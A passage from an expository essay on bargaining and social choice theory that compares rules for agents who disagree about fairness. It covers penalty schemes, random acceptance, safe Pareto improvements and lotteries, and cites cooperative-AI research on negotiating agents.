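In practice, Ann could prepare a list of offers that starts at her fair point and gets worse for both of them at each step. Yudkowsky's example begins with (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Ann may lose more than Ben at each step, as long as he loses something. Ben prepares his own list, and the two should meet unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness. Ann can end her list early if the offers become too lopsided, and accept disagreement instead.

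Yudkowsky adds that a penalty works only if it leaves the other agent worse off in the end. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalise the buyer if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms.

We can apply the same idea to Ann and Ben's original problem. Suppose each will accept a loss only if the other loses at least a quarter as much, measured on the scales used so far. Starting from the Nash outcome, Ann accepts any outcome with

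y ≤ 4 − (8 − x)/4.

Starting from equal gains, Ben accepts any outcome with

x ≤ 5⅓ − (5⅓ − y)/4.

The best outcome that both accept is (4.8, 3.2). Ben loses 0.8 by insisting on his own view, since he would have got 4 by agreeing with Ann. Ann loses about 0.53, since she would have got 5.33 by agreeing with Ben.

The proposal doesn't explain where fair points come from. Yudkowsky points out that utilities have no natural common scale, and assumes that each agent has some "magical" way of finding a fair outcome. This gap matters less than it would in a bargaining solution, because Ann and Ben don't have to find the same outcome.

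### Giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a simpler rule. Each agent states what it considers fair, and each then gets what the other thinks it deserves. If Ann thinks the Nash solution is fair and Ben thinks equal gains are fair, Ann gets 5.33 and Ben gets 4, which is better for both than (4.8, 3.2). A minimal agreement procedure would guarantee them the same point in its first round, but Armstrong's rule stops there.

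Armstrong argued that no rule can do better if neither agent may get more than the other thinks is fair. His rule also gives the agents no reason to exaggerate, because what Ann reports as fair affects only what Ben gets. But it needs an adjustment for generous agents. If Ann believes in equal gains and Ben in the Nash solution, the rule would give Ann 8 and Ben 5.33, which isn't feasible. Armstrong also described the outcome as the best point that gives neither agent more than either fair point does, and on that description they get (5.33, 4) again.

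Ann's report doesn't affect her own share, so she has no selfish reason to be fair to Ben. She could say that he deserves nothing and still get 5.33. One commenter made this objection by describing "pirates", agents that put their own utility first and break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other agent. A pirate would give Ben nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a tiny penalty deters a pirate, because pushing Ben's share down also lowers its own. A slightly spiteful agent needs a larger penalty. If it would give up as much as 0.1 of its own utility to take 1 from Ben, then Ben must make it lose more than 0.1 for each 1 that he loses.

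Another comment considers a population in which some agents are pushovers, who accept whatever Ben calls fair. Suppose a few of Ben's partners are pushovers and the many others hold out for (8, 4). If he claims to believe in equal gains, he gets 5.33 from each pushover. Under Armstrong's rule he still gets 4 from everyone else, so he gains from the claim if even one partner is a pushover. With the quarter penalty he gets only 3.2 from everyone else, so he gains only if more than 3 in 8 of his partners are pushovers.

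Defenders of Armstrong's rule replied that it is a special case of Yudkowsky's, with the penalty set to zero. A steeper penalty gives other agents more reason to adopt your idea of fairness, but it wastes more when they sincerely hold a different one. Armstrong accepted that an agent could threaten to lower its estimate of what the other deserves, but he argued that every system is open to such threats. Even if an agent picked at random dictated the outcome, he said, agents could still promise to be kinder dictators in return for concessions. The commenter who described the pirates thought penalties could shrink towards zero if agents could read and trust each other's decision procedures.

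A small penalty seems worthwhile. If Ann and Ben lower theirs from a quarter to a tenth, they get about (5.17, 3.72), which is close to Armstrong's outcome and still deters a pirate. How steep the penalty should be depends on whom they expect to meet. Ann and Ben may know each other well enough to need almost none, while an agent that deals with thousands of strangers has to consider how many of them are pushovers.

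### Fair sets that always overlap

With several agents, or with ideas of fairness more complicated than a point and a slope, there may be no outcome that everyone accepts. A procedure called nonexploited bargaining deals with this by restricting what an agent may regard as fair.

Each agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and an outcome is a list of everyone's choices. An agent's fair set contains all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, which may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every agent's fair set.

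An agent must always have some way to avoid feeling exploited, so for every outcome, it must regard at least one of its own actions as an acceptable response to what the others are doing. Any random mixture of acceptable responses to the same outcome must also be acceptable. If a sequence of outcomes and acceptable responses approaches a limit, the limiting response must be acceptable at the limiting outcome. The fair set then consists of the outcomes in which the agent's own action is one of its acceptable responses.

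Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires these conditions. It applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a non-empty convex group of points in that set. If the rule also meets the same condition about limits, some point belongs to the group assigned to it. We combine the agents' rules into one rule that assigns to each outcome all the combinations of acceptable responses. The theorem then guarantees an outcome in which every agent is already responding acceptably, so that outcome is in every fair set.

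A Pareto optimum in the overlap is then easy to find. We keep only the outcomes that are best for the first agent, then the best of those for the second, and so on. The remaining outcomes can't be improved for one agent without hurting another.

The restriction rules out flat refusal. If Ann regards only one outcome as fair, she has no acceptable response when Ben does something incompatible with it. An agent with a suitable fair set can cooperate less, until it no longer considers itself exploited.

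Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma illustrate the procedure. In each, cooperating lowers an agent's own utility by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. If Ann cooperates with probability p and Ben with probability q, her utility is 2q − p and his is 2p − q.

In the first version, Ann and Ben each feel exploited if the other gets more. Ann therefore requires p to be no higher than q, and Ben requires q to be no higher than p, so they must cooperate with equal probability. Of the outcomes this allows, both prefer certain cooperation, which gives them 1 each.

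In the second, each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. Ann's fair point is therefore 1.1 for herself and 0.8 for Ben. For each unit she falls short of 1.1, she requires Ben to fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. In terms of probabilities, this means

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Ben has the same condition with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that meets both conditions has p = q = 23/30, which gives each about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement and only about 0.03 from the penalty.

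If Ben had asked only for equality, the result would still be 0.77 each, so Ann's demand would have left her 0.23 worse off. But when Ben also asks for too much, Ann gains nothing by asking only for equality. To gain anything, she would have to accept his fair point outright, and even then she would get only 0.8. The rule punishes excessive demands, but once Ann and Ben have both made them, neither has much reason to back down.

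In the third version, Ann again wants only to avoid getting less than Ben, while Ben always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as he does. Every outcome where Ben cooperates is then acceptable to both. These range from (1, 1), where Ann always cooperates, to (2, −1), where she never does. They are all Pareto optimal, so the procedure picks one arbitrarily. It might help to apply the agents' ideas of fairness again to the remaining outcomes, but the proof would no longer apply, because it requires each agent to be free to choose its own action, and agents lose that freedom when only certain combinations of actions are left.

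### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

All these rules need a range of deals, including some that are worse for both sides than their fair points. Often only one offer is available, but an agent can still make the other side do worse on average by sometimes refusing it.

For the disagreement between (12, 12) and (11, 13), a comment on Yudkowsky's post suggested that Ann accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent, and that both otherwise defect throughout, for a payoff of 8 each. Ben then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what he would get by agreeing to (12, 12), and Ann expects 10.4. Ben is therefore indifferent between a fair offer and an unfair one, the same weakness that the pirates exposed in Armstrong's rule. Ann can remove it by accepting slightly less often.

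In the ultimatum game, the standard illustration, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer tries to keep 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer's expected gain is just under 5. If the proposer tries to keep 9, the probability is just under 5/9. In general, the acceptance probability is just below the proposer's fair gain divided by the gain the proposer asks for.

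The proposer can't do better than to offer 5, but a responder who follows the random rule still accepts some unfair offers. This responder expects about 3.3 from an offer of 4, while one who always refuses anything below 5 gets nothing. If the proposer and the responder honestly disagree by one unit about what is fair, the random rule leaves both expecting less than if they agreed, but still more than nothing.

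For Ann and Ben, the chance of agreement depends on who makes the offer. If Ben proposes equal gains, Ann accepts with a probability just under 3/4 (4 ÷ 5⅓). If Ann proposes the Nash outcome, Ben accepts with a probability just under 2/3 (5⅓ ÷ 8).

| Response to the disagreement | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky's rule, penalty of a quarter | 4.8 | 3.2 |
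| Yudkowsky's rule, penalty of a tenth | 5.17 | 3.72 |
| Armstrong's rule | 5.33 | 4 |
| Ben proposes, Ann accepts at random | just under 4 | just under 4 |
| Ann proposes, Ben accepts at random | just under 5.33 | just under 2.67 |

Armstrong's outcome is better for both than either version of random acceptance, because a refusal destroys the whole gain, including the part that nobody disputes. But random acceptance works when the only choice is yes or no. It also doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Ben's, because the probability depends only on the ratio of two of the proposer's gains.

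The responder needs to know the proposer's utility function, so a proposer can gain by misrepresenting it. Suppose Ben persuades Ann that equal gains would be worth only 4.2 to him, barely more than the 4 he would get at her fair point. She then accepts about 95 per cent of the time, and his actual expected utility is about 5.1.

Repeated offers create another problem. If the responder would still accept an even split after refusing a worse one, the proposer can first try to keep 9, which succeeds about 5 times in 9, and offer 5 if that fails. This gives the proposer about 7.2 on average. The responder can prevent this by making each refusal final, but a proposer sometimes has a good reason to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. It's hard to tell such a proposer from one who was testing the responder's limits.

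### What honest disagreement costs

These rules matter only if sincere agents disagree about fairness. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one side considers the Nash solution fair and the other considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair, and notes that cooperation can then fail even if everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. If Ann and Ben flatly refused offers they considered unfair, they would lose everything over the small difference between (8, 4) and (6.86, 4.57), while Armstrong's rule would give them (6.86, 4).

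*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies the problem in machine learning. The motivating case is companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them against each other. The paper uses "normative disagreement" to mean that the systems follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

In the simplest example, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and a shared coin toss, worth (3, 1.5), gives the highest product. Each option can therefore be defended by a reasonable principle. Impartial principles can still rule out some demands. For example, none of them favours (1, 11) over (15, 10).

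Stastny and colleagues compared games like this with games that have one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained agents with learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically still cooperated. In the asymmetric bargaining games, they did somewhat worse when both had learned the same impartial principle and much worse when they had learned different ones. In one game, an agent mistook its partner's attempt to follow a different impartial principle for defection and punished it.

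Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again at random from its set, and it punished only real defection. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no principle in common. However, flexible agents were easy to exploit. If an agent was willing to maximise either the total payoff or a measure that penalises inequality, a partner who accepted only the inequality measure always got it.

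The games were small, the agents knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the list of principles themselves, so we can't infer from the experiments how often advanced systems would disagree. But the experiments show that training each agent to cooperate isn't enough, and that a flexible agent loses out when the other side is inflexible. Yudkowsky's penalty is meant for this situation, since it lets an agent accept part of another's view of fairness without rewarding the other for being stubborn.

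### Improving on failure without agreeing about fairness

Ann and Ben might also keep their demands and try to make failure to agree less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the destruction of war, and neither party has to give up its claim or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

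*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when agents would choose such an arrangement for themselves. In its model, each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both get nothing. This can happen if each insists on its favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

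DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program first computes what would happen under the original demands. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their demands. The assistants could use this step to agree to replace any clash with the third slot.

But the agents may disagree about which improvement to make, which leaves them with a smaller bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the agents choose an efficient outcome from those in both sets. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, neither agent has reason to object to a set that guarantees each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, each agent is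 guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's. The first assistant can safely accept (1, 1) because the second then gets only 1, the same as if it had conceded the first slot. The second therefore gains nothing by holding out. If the first also offered outcomes that gave the second more than 1, the second might have a reason to refuse the first slot.

For Ann and Ben, the guarantee is weak. Their efficient outcomes run from (0, 8) to (12, 2), so the lowest efficient payoffs are 2 for Ben and 0 for Ann, which is no better for her than the disagreement point. If they first agreed to consider only the outcomes between their two fair points, the lowest payoffs would be 5.33 for Ann and 4 for Ben, which is Armstrong's outcome again. The guarantee is more valuable when failure is worse than giving in. If failure meant the court case that lowers Ann's utility by 12, a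 guarantee of 0 would be worth a lot to her.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their guarantee can't be raised in general without further assumptions. The result already assumes that each agent is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that the programs can read each other exactly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies how to find safe Pareto improvements in three settings. It gives efficient methods for some cases, but shows that in others even deciding whether an improvement exists is computationally hard.

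*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out further work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Safe Pareto improvements are attractive mainly because they let agents reduce the damage from conflict without agreeing on what is fair or shifting bargaining power. One danger is that making conflict less harmful encourages bolder demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. If Ann expects a lottery instead of a war, she may ask for more than she would have before. Ben might then refuse to take part unless he is confident that her demands don't depend on his participation. The agenda leaves the exact form of this condition open.

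A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* argued that smart agents don't need safe Pareto improvements, because randomly rejecting some unfair offers makes excessive demands unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that this holds only if the other agent knows the policy before it commits itself. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may make the demand, each expecting the other to give way. Each would have done better to ask for less, but neither can change its demand by the time it learns of the other's.

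## Whether a joint agent may settle a tie by lottery

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give Ann and Ben a lottery between the same two plans, and differ only in its odds. It isn't obvious that a joint agent should use a lottery at all, since a single rational agent has no reason to randomize unless it considers its options equally good. The need for a lottery is easiest to see in voting, where two people can deadlock before anyone has assigned utilities.

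### Two voters and two options

A social choice rule is resolute if it always names exactly one winner. Two fairness requirements are anonymity, which means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot, and neutrality, which means that renaming the options renames the winner in the same way and changes nothing else. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof that no rule for two voters and two options is resolute, anonymous and neutral.

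Suppose there are two options, X and Y. Ann prefers X, Ben prefers Y, and the rule picks X. If we swap X and Y on both ballots, neutrality requires the rule to pick Y. But the result is the same as if Ann and Ben had traded ballots, so anonymity requires the rule to still pick X. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks Y at first.

In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out when larger groups have this problem. An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding 1 and allowing repeats. Two voters have the problem with any even number of options. Three voters can use majority rule for two options but have the problem with three. Six voters always have it, because every whole number from 2 upwards is a sum of 2s and 3s.

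*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves Moulin's condition with group theory. The proof uses all the renamings of the options that leave the collection of ballots unchanged, including the trivial one that changes nothing. The rule can only name an option that none of these renamings moves. Every renaming except the trivial one changes every strict ranking, so the ballots fall into blocks with one ballot for each renaming, and the number of renamings must divide the number of voters. The renamings also sort the options into groups whose members can take each other's places, and the size of each group divides the number of renamings. If each option is moved by at least one renaming, every group has at least two members, so the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, all greater than one, as in Moulin's condition.

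Some of the rules that pass this test are useless. Suppose Ann and Ben can also choose disagreement, and both rank it last. (This requires Ben's favourite to be worth slightly more than nothing to Ann.) Two voters and three options meet Moulin's condition, so a rule exists. But exchanging the two favourites leaves only disagreement in place, so the rule can treat Ann and Ben alike only by choosing disagreement, which gives them both nothing.

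Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, cite a second theorem of Moulin's that excludes such results. If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never names an option when there is another that everyone prefers, it exists only if no number from 2 up to the number of options divides the number of voters. No such rule exists for two voters. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) attributes the stricter condition to Moulin without mentioning efficiency. Without that requirement, the condition would wrongly exclude the case of two voters and three options.

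Ann and Ben therefore have to give something up. They can favour an agent, as a committee does when its president breaks ties, or favour an option, for example by ranking the options in advance and choosing the higher-ranked one in a tie. Bubboloni and Gori point out that the first method violates anonymity and the second neutrality. Xia looks for rules that violate these requirements only when no rule could satisfy both, but two opposed ballots are such a case.

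Information beyond the preferences can also break the tie. Ben may have got his way last time, or one plan may stand out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. Otherwise, Ann and Ben can let the rule return a lottery. A fair coin toss between their two favourite plans stays the same when the plans are swapped, as disagreement did, but it gives them expected utilities of (6, 5) instead of nothing.

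If the rule uses only how Ann and Ben rank the two plans, only even odds treat them alike. The Nash solution gives different odds because it also uses the utility each would get if they failed to agree.

### The same gap in weighted sums

Weighted sums run into the same problem when two agents divide a dollar and each values every cent equally. If Ann gets a share s and the weights are a for Ann and b for Ben, the sum is

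as + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)s.

The weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities is highest when whoever has the larger weight gets the whole dollar. If their weights are equal, every division gives the same sum, so the joint agent has no reason to prefer an even split to any other.

Ann and Ben's frontier works the same way, since every point on it ties when their utilities are weighted 1 to 2. A joint agent with these weights could accept the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian lottery, which give Ann's favourite chances of 2/3, 4/7 and 4/9 respectively, but it couldn't choose among them.

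Ann and Ben can get the odds they want by drawing lots for the joint agent's weights when they build it. With weights of 1 to 1, it will choose Ann's favourite, and with weights of 1 to 3, it will choose Ben's, so neither version has a tie to break. If they build the first version with probability 2/3 and the second otherwise, their expected utilities are (8, 4), the Nash outcome.

A lottery can waste part of the gain when the frontier is curved. In the tariff negotiation, the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. Suppose a fair coin decides which of them the joint agent will serve exclusively. The tariff is then either 0 or 1, and each side has an expected utility of 0.5. A certain tariff of one quarter would give the candidate the same 0.5 and the Union 0.75. To avoid waste, the lottery must be between outcomes that tie for the highest weighted sum of utilities under a single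 pair of weights. Ann and Ben's two favourites meet this condition, but if the joint agent will make other decisions later, they should draw lots only over this decision and keep the joint agent's weights fixed.

### Giving each agent a chance to decide

Under random dictatorship, a fair coin toss determines which agent chooses for both. Neither agent has a reason to lie, because an agent's choice matters only if it wins the toss, and then it gets what it chose. If Ann would pick (12, 2) and Ben would pick (0, 8), their expected utilities are (6, 5), the same as in the vote.

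An unrestricted dictator could seriously harm the other agent. In *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, Salamanca studies a version in which the dictator's demand needs the other agents' consent, so it can't leave them worse off than if there were no deal. In one example, a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her and $10 to the only buyer. If she dictates, she charges $10, and if he dictates, he pays nothing. On average each gains $5, as they would if they agreed on a price of $5.

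Suppose the seller pays a 60 per cent tax on any income above $5. She keeps only $7 of a $10 price, so the coin toss gives either (7, 0) or (0, 10), which average (3.5, 5). A sale at $5 would give them (5, 5). Salamanca repairs the procedure using Nash's independence axiom. Without the tax, the coin toss averages (5, 5), which is still feasible with the tax, so by independence it should be the solution there too.

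The same step changes the result for Ann and Ben, although their coin toss wastes nothing. If their frontier continued in a straight line to (16, 0), Ann would choose that point and Ben would choose (0, 8), which average to the Nash outcome, (8, 4). An equal chance to decide can therefore support (6, 5) or (8, 4), depending on whether Ann's choice as dictator is her actual favourite or an imaginary plan that leaves Ben with nothing.

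Salamanca is mainly interested in agents with private information. Suppose only the seller knows whether the object is good or poor. A good one is worth $5 to her and $10 to the buyer, while a poor one is worth nothing to her and $5 to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is good, so on average it is worth $7 to him.

A seller who can dictate terms and has a good object can do better than demanding $7. She can charge $10 and accept a 50 per cent chance of no sale, on the understanding that she would have sold a poor object for $5 with certainty. She has no incentive to pass off a poor object as good, because she would gain $5 on average either way. A buyer who hears a demand for $7 should therefore suspect a poor object and refuse. Salamanca concludes that the seller should insist on this plan whatever the quality of her object. The plan sometimes prevents a worthwhile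 trade, so private information can make the procedure wasteful even without a tax.

### Whether a toss can be better than both its results

An agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a lottery to both of its results. If it values Ann's favourite at F and Ben's at G, it values a lottery with a chance p of Ann's favourite at

pF + (1 − p)G,

which is never more than the larger of F and G. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a joint agent of this kind, so it allows a toss as a way to break ties but never as an improvement on both plans.

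Peitler uses this argument against the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. His axiom of "no benefit of randomization" requires that an outcome chosen without lotteries still be among the best when lotteries are allowed. The Nash solution maximises the product, so without lotteries it selects Ann's favourite (24) over Ben's (0). With lotteries, it selects (8, 4) instead, and Ann's favourite for certain is no longer among the best outcomes, which violates the axiom.

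Peitler shows that this axiom and some standard ones lead to relative utilitarianism in the form Pivato defends, which gives Ann her favourite. He thinks an arbitrator can be fair by considering both agents equally, without making their results or their chances equal. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

Diamond (1967) took the opposite view in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical people who want it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a fair coin. If it doesn't matter which of them gets the good, the two policies are equally good under expected utility theory. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

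Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a similar choice between two patients who need the same kidney.

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | The first patient gets the kidney | The second patient gets it |
| No toss | The first patient gets the kidney | The first patient gets it |

If the kidney does equal good in either patient, the policies have equally good results however the coin lands. The principle of State Dominance then requires us to rank the policies equally. Diamond's judgement violates it because he evaluates the policies ex ante, before the toss, when only the coin-toss policy gives both patients a chance. Ex post, after the toss, one patient has the kidney and the other doesn't under either policy.

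Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turn Diamond's view into a precise theory. They still require the joint agent to follow unanimous preferences, but replace expected utility with weaker conditions. If the joint agent considers two plans equally good, it must be indifferent between a lottery that gives the first plan a 1 in 3 chance and the second a 2 in 3 chance, and a lottery with those chances swapped. The same holds for other odds. If the agents it serves disagree about two such plans, it must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between the plans to either one. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements imply that the joint agent maximises a quadratic function of the agents' utilities.

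When both utilities are positive, the Nash product xy is one such function. The Nash solution can therefore give weight to equal chances, which is irrational according to Peitler's argument. Ann's favourite and Ben's favourite have different Nash products, so the solution doesn't give the two even odds.

### Why not toss again?

A joint agent that values the toss itself seems to have a reason to repeat it. Suppose it applies the Nash solution to Ann and Ben's problem, holds the lottery and draws Ann's favourite, (12, 2). If it then applies the Nash solution again, this outcome has a product of 24 and another lottery has a product of 32, so it draws again. It would do the same if it had drawn Ben's favourite. It would also pay a small fee for each new draw, and the fees could use up the whole gain.

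Epstein and Segal answer that the joint agent should remember the first draw. Ben's claim has changed because he has already had his chance. After the draw, the joint agent should judge each option by the whole plan it would complete, including that draw. Keeping Ann's favourite completes the original plan, worth (8, 4), with a product of 32. Drawing again would reduce her overall chance to 4 in 9 and make the plan worth (5.33, 5.33), with a product of about 28.4. The joint agent therefore keeps the first result.

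Remembering the draw can leave its loser worse off, as another of Epstein and Segal's examples shows. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. The first unit of money is worth 2 to each person and the second is worth 1 more. The best plan by the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2. A planner who applied the product rule afresh would then give the loser both units of money, leaving the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, but one who remembers the draw keeps the even split. Epstein and Segal count this consistency as a virtue. The loser might reasonably ask why having had a chance at the health should count against getting more of the money.

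Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, objected that people already face chance in the accidents of birth and life, and asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal reply that they favour a toss only between plans that are equally good for society. If a natural lottery that counts has already taken place, another may make things worse, though their theory doesn't determine which past lotteries count. Ann and Ben can narrow down which ones count by using only events that they both agree to beforehand. If Ann proposed using their birth order, Ben could refuse because he would already know whether he had lost.

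### Including the toss in the outcome

A common reply to Diamond is that he describes outcomes without saying how they came about. Bradley and Stefánsson cite the philosopher John Broome for the idea that the description should include this if a fair procedure matters. Getting the kidney after a toss and getting it by decree are then different outcomes, so a joint agent can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility.

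Peitler agrees in part. He accepts that people may mind losing less when they had a chance of winning, and may enjoy winning more when the other person had one too. To exclude these feelings, he proposes imagining a toss made in secret. A rational arbitrator can prefer a public toss to a decree if people care about the procedure, but she can't prefer a secret toss to both its possible results. Peitler adds that coins appeal partly because they break ties and restrain biased arbitrators, and neither use conflicts with expected utility.

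It is hard to say exactly what the new descriptions should include. Suppose Ann and Ben each value losing to a toss 1 more than losing to a decree. After a toss, Ann's favourite is worth 12 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and Ben's favourite is worth 1 to Ann and 8 to Ben. With a weight of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, these outcomes score 18 and 17, while either favourite by decree scores 16. The joint agent now prefers a toss, but it wants Ann's probability of winning to be as close to 1 as possible without reaching it. The descriptions therefore have to include the odds as well as the fact that a toss took place.

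Including the odds in an outcome's description raises a problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Its proof compares lotteries over any outcomes, including lotteries that yield one outcome for certain. But no lottery can yield "Ann's favourite after a fair toss" for certain, because then the toss wouldn't have been fair. Bradley and Stefánsson caution that it isn't clear whether redescription can accommodate Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

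Bradley and Stefánsson consider changing the theory of value instead. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, a planner who adds up what each policy is worth to the patients before the outcome is known may prefer the coin toss. They find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility allow this preference only under special assumptions about how the patients' attitudes to risk relate to the planner's attitude to inequality. They favour a theory in which chances are themselves goods that people and planners can care about. This fits Diamond's judgement well, but Ann and Ben would have to give up the kind of utility function that all the bargaining solutions assume.

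### Drawing lots before the joint agent exists

Ann and Ben can keep their utility functions if they draw lots before they combine. Each would rather have their own favourite for certain but accepts the lottery because the other won't give way, so no single agent prefers the lottery to both of its possible results. They form the joint agent after the draw, and it can maximise expected utility from then on.

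The draw must be binding, since the loser will want to cancel it. Critch's machine picks its policy by a random draw at the outset, so the draw is binding if Ann and Ben start the machine before anyone knows the result.

Peitler would probably object that this only moves the irrationality to an earlier stage, because he thinks a group's collective decision should itself be rational. His position is persuasive for a group that decides repeatedly and could waste its gains on repeated draws, but less so for two people deciding once whether to become a group. The joint agent should have coherent preferences because it will have many choices to make, and Ann and Ben can give it those preferences after the draw.

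### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty

Ann and Ben may also be unsure which problem the joint agent will face. Suppose it is equally likely to be their usual problem or one where Ann's favourite is worth (8, 0), Ben's is worth (0, 12) and disagreement is still at (0, 0). They can apply a rule to their expected utilities now, or wait to apply it until they know the problem.

| Rule | Expected utilities if they wait | Expected utilities if they agree now |
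|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 5) | (6, 7) |
| Egalitarian | (5.07, 5.07) | (6.4, 6.4) |
| Sum with equal weights | (6, 7) | (6, 7) |

If Ann and Ben wait and then use the Nash solution, they get (8, 4) in the first problem and (4, 6) in the second. If they use it now, they plan to carry out Ann's favourite in the first problem and Ben's in the second, because each agent then gets its way in the problem where it gains more for each unit the other gives up. The weighted sum gives this plan whether they wait or not.

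Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows how restrictive this property is. His linearity condition amounts to requiring that the timing of the agreement make no difference to what the agents expect. Any Pareto optimal rule that satisfies it is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody lose by agreeing early. Any Pareto optimal rule that satisfies concavity and independence of irrelevant alternatives is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

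The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and independence but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so agreeing early must sometimes leave someone worse off. Suppose the second problem instead offers a single deal, worth (1, 10). If Ann and Ben wait, they expect (4.5, 7), but if they apply the Nash solution now, they get (6.5, 6). Ben prefers to wait and Ann doesn't, so they also have to negotiate the timing.

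Myerson's result supports giving a long-lived joint agent fixed weights. Peitler describes Baris's version of the result, which doesn't depend on the units of utility and leads to relative utilitarianism. But fixed weights still leave ties, and a lottery to settle them creates uncertainty, which Ann and Ben can judge before or after the draw. The Nash solution calls for a draw and, if they apply it afresh afterwards, a second draw. They can avoid the second draw by applying the solution only once, when they create the joint agent.

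Planning ahead can also make a lottery unnecessary. The early Nash plan in the table contains no lottery, because uncertainty about which problem will arise already gives each agent a chance to get its way. A joint agent that faces many different decisions will probably need few lotteries if Ann and Ben choose its weights with all those decisions in mind.

### What would settle the matter

Ann and Ben can test part of Diamond's disagreement with Peitler by asking whether they would value a public toss more than a secret one with the same odds. If they would, their utilities should include that difference, and a joint agent that maximises expected utility can take it into account. If they wouldn't, but still believe that each of them is owed a chance, they disagree with Peitler about morality, and learning more about their preferences won't resolve that.

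Ann and Ben can use a lottery without settling whether a joint agent may use one, as long as they hold the draw before the joint agent exists. They still have to choose the odds. If only their rankings of the two plans count, the odds are even. The three bargaining solutions depend in different ways on what each of them would get without an agreement. The Nash odds shift in Ben's favour if his fallback is better, so he has a reason to improve it before the draw, and Ann has a reason to make it worse.

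## Whether threats should shape the fallback

Ann has a reason to make Ben's fallback worse under all three bargaining solutions. On their usual frontier, if disagreement leaves Ann with d and Ben with e, the Nash solution gives Ann

8 + d/2 − e,

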